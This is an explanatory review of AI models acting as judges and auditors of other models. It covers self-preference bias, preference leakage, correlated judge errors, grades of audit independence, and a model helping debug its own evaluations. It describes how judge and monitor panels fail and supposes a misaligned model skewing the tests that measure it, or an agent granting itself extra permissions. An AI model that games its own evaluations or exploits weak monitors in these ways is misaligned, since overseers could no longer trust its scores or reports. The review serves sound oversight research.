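If a model ranks its own answer third and the other seven judges rank it fifth on average, the model's bias is two positions. The quality of the answer cancels out because all eight judges rank the same text. On this measure, Opus 5 favoured itself by 0.97 positions and Qwen 3.8 27B by 0.32.

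Comparing judges' scores instead of their rankings can mislead, even when they score the same answer, because some judges are stricter with everyone. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 positions higher, presumably because it was even harsher on its competitors' answers.

Rank bias is also a flawed measure, because the other judges' ranks are not a neutral reference. A judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other answers down. If all eight judges favoured themselves equally, this effect would account for about an eighth of the measured bias.

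### Judges that favour their own answers

All eight judges in the medical study favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judge was wrong about a particular answer. But the judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly, because a correct ranking has only one answer in each place.

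The bias was almost the same, at 1.26 positions, when the judges had no scoring criteria, and smaller, at 0.5 to 0.6 positions, when they ranked simulated patient consultations.

The judges were biased even when they couldn't see the authors' names. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The judges therefore seem to respond mainly to something in the text, such as its style, formatting or way of reasoning.

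The bias also varied a lot between judges and was largest for the two OpenAI models, at 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.22 for Terra. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models were the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarks. If the judges in those benchmarks have a similar bias, researchers who pick the most popular judge for convenience may be unintentionally giving OpenAI's models an advantage.

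One might expect less bias when the judge only has to answer specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains a comma. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges. They used instructions and coding tests that a program can check, so they knew the right verdicts. For each judge they calculated

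ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A judge that passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. Because the ratio divides by the judge's leniency towards unrelated models, a judge that is equally lenient with all models doesn't count as biased.

On the coding tests, most judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but it compares two kinds of rare error, because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On the simpler instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

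Favouritism may not be the whole explanation. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code will probably misunderstand it again when it checks the code. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remained after they controlled for difficulty and judge quality, but such controls can't fully rule out a blind spot specific to one model. The faulty code passes either way, so the result for the developer is similar.

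Pombal and colleagues also used a medical benchmark whose criteria no program can check. Self-preference shifted models' scores there by up to 10 points, and was worse on subjective matters like communication than on accuracy. But two judges from Meta's Llama family were stricter with their own answers than with other models' answers. This evidence is weaker because the reference was a majority vote of five judge models rather than a known correct answer.

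### Studies that find little or no self-preference

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the five models. Żatuchin asked whether a model chose its own text more often than expected, given that text's popularity with all the models and the judge's general liking for model-written text.

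On average, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than this. The 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The reanalysis had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, so a large effect is unlikely for these models.

All five models did strongly prefer text written by AI. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in whether models have the same preferences, but anyone can repeat his calculations from public data.

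He also reviews other studies, and their results are mixed:

- Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.
- Roytburg and colleagues found that only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference survived a stricter statistical test.
- Chen, Wei and colleagues found that strong judges mostly preferred their own answers to checkable questions because those answers were right.
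- A different team led by Chen rewrote both answers in the same style, which cut self-preference by a third to a half.
- Awuni and colleagues never let a judge score its own answers, and still found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Żatuchin's data come from models released by 2024, which were choosing between human and AI text. The judges in the medical study were much newer and ranked AI answers against one another, so these results are less contradictory than they look. The safest reading is that self-preference occurs with some judges and tasks but not others. A developer therefore can't rely on a correction from another study and would have to test its own judge on its own task.

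The shared bias toward AI-written text may be the harder problem for evaluation designers. If every judge model rates such text higher than people do, replacing a model's own judge with a competitor's will not remove the bias.

### Preference leakage through training data

Models from different developers can also be related through their training data. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 to write example answers, trains its own model on them, and then has GPT-5 compare that model with rival models. The company's model has learned to write like the judge, so the judge may prefer its answers even when they are no better.

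Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem preference leakage in 2025. According to Żatuchin, they found that judges favoured related models, including those that had inherited something from the judge and those in its family. The developer chooses both the source of the examples and the judge, and may use the same model for both because it is the best available.

Preference leakage is harder to spot than family membership, which is usually clear from a model's name. Developers seldom publish a full list of the models that generated their training data. Text from popular chatbots is also common on the web, so a developer may unintentionally train a model on text from the chatbot that later judges it.

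### What Anthropic's self-preference test can detect

Anthropic has a practical reason to worry about self-preference, since it relies on Claude models to review the behaviour of other Claude models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge in Anthropic's main automated audit of its successor, Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 describes a test of whether Claude judges Claude more leniently than other models. The judge read records of an AI agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as the agent giving itself extra permissions, and scored the agent's safety from 0 to 10. Anthropic told the judge either that Claude had produced the record or that another company's model had. All of the records actually came from a model that was not among the judges.

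Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably higher scores to records labelled as Claude's, especially when reminded that they were Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similarly small difference for that model and a somewhat larger one for Sonnet 4.6. The May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 also includes a self-preference test.

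This design isolates the effect of the label because only the stated author changes. But it can't detect a judge that favours Claude's way of writing, because that preference would affect the score equally under either label. Anthropic acknowledges that the test doesn't show whether a judge can recognise its own work unprompted. In the medical study, where the judges saw no names, Opus 5 still favoured its own answers by almost a full position. A model could therefore pass Anthropic's test and still be biased when it reviews real Claude transcripts.

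A better test would also have each judge score transcripts it had actually produced, and would compare those scores with scores from people and unrelated models.

### How nine judges can be worth two

A judge with no self-preference at all can still be a poor check if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Suppose a model misses a fault with probability a and its judge misses it with probability b. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

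ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

If a model and its judge each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 1% of faults get past both. At ρ = 0.44, about 5% do. At ρ = 1, the full 10% do, because the judge catches nothing the model missed.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, averaging n of them reduces random error only as much as averaging

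n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Ten judges with ρ = 0 are worth ten, and ten with ρ = 1 are worth one. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a thousand judges are worth no more than two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If nine judges are worth exactly two independent ones, then

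9 / (1 + 8ρ) = 2, so ρ ≈ 0.44.

Kohli's measured average was slightly lower, at 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps between actual and independent judges' accuracy. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

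Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity is probably not the main cause, because the panel was also worth only about two judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Newer and more accurate judges may be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth

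3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

independent judges. In a larger comparison of six leading models, those from different developers were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with one another (0.40).

Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence can make a small difference between two models look conclusive. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. When Hossain and colleagues analysed such votes as if they were independent, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared once they treated each pair of answers as one observation.

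### Three scales of independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit's independence on three scales instead of calling it independent or not. The scales cover who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the system being audited, and who could falsify the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the system | Who could falsify the evidence undetected |
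|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model and tools | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the overseen party pays | At most a cloud provider | A provider that invents a record before anyone signs it |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No AI components and no route to the data | Someone who breaks into the secure hardware |

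The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's own auditor would get 3 on the first scale, but 0 overall if it ran the developer's model and relied on that model's account of events. If a developer won't disclose where its model came from, the second grade can't exceed 1, which gives some protection against hidden preference leakage.

The second scale covers shared technology, which rules about auditors' fees and contracts leave out. Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate its models, would get at most 2 for control. If Accenture's staff used Claude to analyse Claude's records, the audit would get 0 or 1 for shared technology, however honest the staff were.

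Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that an internal audit using a model from the same family would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the system had missed and that left a trace in the logs. An outside firm with unrelated technology and secure records would find and report at least 77.3% of each kind of fault they considered. These figures follow from assumptions, not measurements. The first assumes that 90% of the auditing model's misses come from weaknesses it shares with the system, which leaves it catching 9.9% of the faults, and that the internal team reports 60% of what the model catches:

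0.099 × 0.6 ≈ 5.9%.

With other plausible values, this figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if auditing models from several developers are no less correlated than Kohli's judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating the figures as detection rates for real systems.

Using the lowest grade as the overall grade is also crude. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team with unrelated technology and secure records gets an overall grade of 1, but finds more faults in the worst case (51.6%) than an audit with a 2 on every scale (45.8%). They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. If an operator can rewrite the logs without leaving a trace, an auditor who relies on those logs can't detect the rewriting. This holds whatever percentages are assumed, whoever pays the auditor, and whatever AI model the auditor uses.

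### Claude Opus 4.6 helps to debug its own tests

In the same February 2026 system card, Anthropic said it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It wrote that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurement of its own capabilities. It also warned that, as models improve and deadlines stay tight, staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

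Anthropic judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be low because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence may have come from software the model had helped repair. But Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings, and outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own tests. Anthropic didn't say which evaluations Opus 4.6 had worked on, so readers can't tell how much of the evidence was free of its influence.

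In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who praised Anthropic for disclosing so much but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". Wildeford wanted independent evaluators with real authority.

A model can distort its own tests without having hidden goals. Suppose a coding test with 1,000 tasks wrongly fails the model on 40 of them and wrongly passes it on another 40, so the errors cancel out. The developer asks the model to find out why it failed so many tasks. The model fixes the 40 false failures, but nobody asks about the passes. Its score is now 4 percentage points too high, even though every fix was legitimate. Human engineers make this mistake too, but a model can repair far more tests in a day, and it may be less able to notice passes it didn't deserve.

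On tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so the worrying errors are those that lower the score. A fault that stops the model from completing a task makes the model look safer, and a developer in a hurry has less reason to investigate.

Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.8 reports that the company ran most of the model's evaluations itself, and it includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but the reviewer belongs to the model family being assessed. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and did not attribute the change to models repairing their own tests. Still, the argument about Opus 4.6 relied on confidence that Anthropic's models lack dangerous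 goals, so it becomes weaker for newer models if that confidence falls.

### Choosing less related judges

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to ignore a model's scores for itself. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. One of the eight judges behind each average was the model itself. Without that judge, the averages become roughly

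Sol: 4.30 + 2.94/8 ≈ 4.67 and Sonnet 5: 4.39 + 0.65/8 ≈ 4.47,

so Sonnet 5 moves ahead.

Excluding the whole family is safer, but different judges then score each model, which can be unfair if some are more generous. Suppose judge A gives every answer 9 out of 10, and judges B and C give every answer 7. None of them is biased towards itself. If no model judges itself, model A averages 7 while models B and C average 8, because only A isn't scored by the generous judge. Adjusting for each judge's usual strictness fixes this. Excluding related models also doesn't prevent preference leakage if the developer doesn't know that the models are related.

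Using judges from several developers reduces the influence of any one model's self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote of five judges from different families was less biased than its members, but still somewhat biased. Mixing judges helps less with shared mistakes, because the leading models' errors match closely.

Adding weaker judges can help because they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, openly available ones. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. To know which panel suits its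 task, a developer would need to test them on some questions whose answers it already trusts.

A developer can avoid using judge models when a program can check the answer, such as whether a text contains commas. But programs check only what their developers thought to include, and many important questions, such as whether medical advice is tactful, have no such test.

### Human spot checks and tamper-evident records

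People can provide the trusted answers, and they don't have to check everything. In Kohli's data, 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. If a developer had people check 50 of these at random, the chance of finding no errors would be

0.91^50 ≈ 0.9%,

so even this small check would almost certainly reveal that unanimous verdicts were not fully reliable. Checking only the cases where judges disagree would miss the problem completely. But if just 1% of verdicts were wrong, 50 checks would find nothing about 60% of the time, so small samples are a poor way to look for rare but serious faults.

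Judge models also can't replace as much human work as developers might hope. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's scores can cut the number of trusted human labels needed by more than half. This is a serious limit for a company testing its most capable model, because it has no stronger model to use as the judge. The human raters also need to be independent and competent, and they can be less so when the developer chooses them.

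Tamper-evident records help with a different problem, that of someone changing the evidence after an evaluation. The evaluation software signs each record and computes a short code from its contents. An outside witness keeps a code that covers the whole collection. If anyone later edits a record, the codes no longer match.

These records prove that nobody has altered the evidence since it was signed, but not that the evidence was complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that found it might have saved only part of the content from 82 web addresses in its records. For 74 of them, the saved file was exactly as long as the software's limit. A signature on such a file would still be valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the software finished reading.

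When a model has repaired its own tests, a signed log of every change would let an outside evaluator review the repairs later. The evaluator could also run an older model on both the original and repaired tests. If the new model's score rose by 4 points and the older model's didn't change, the repairs might still be legitimate, but the evaluator would know which changes to read first.
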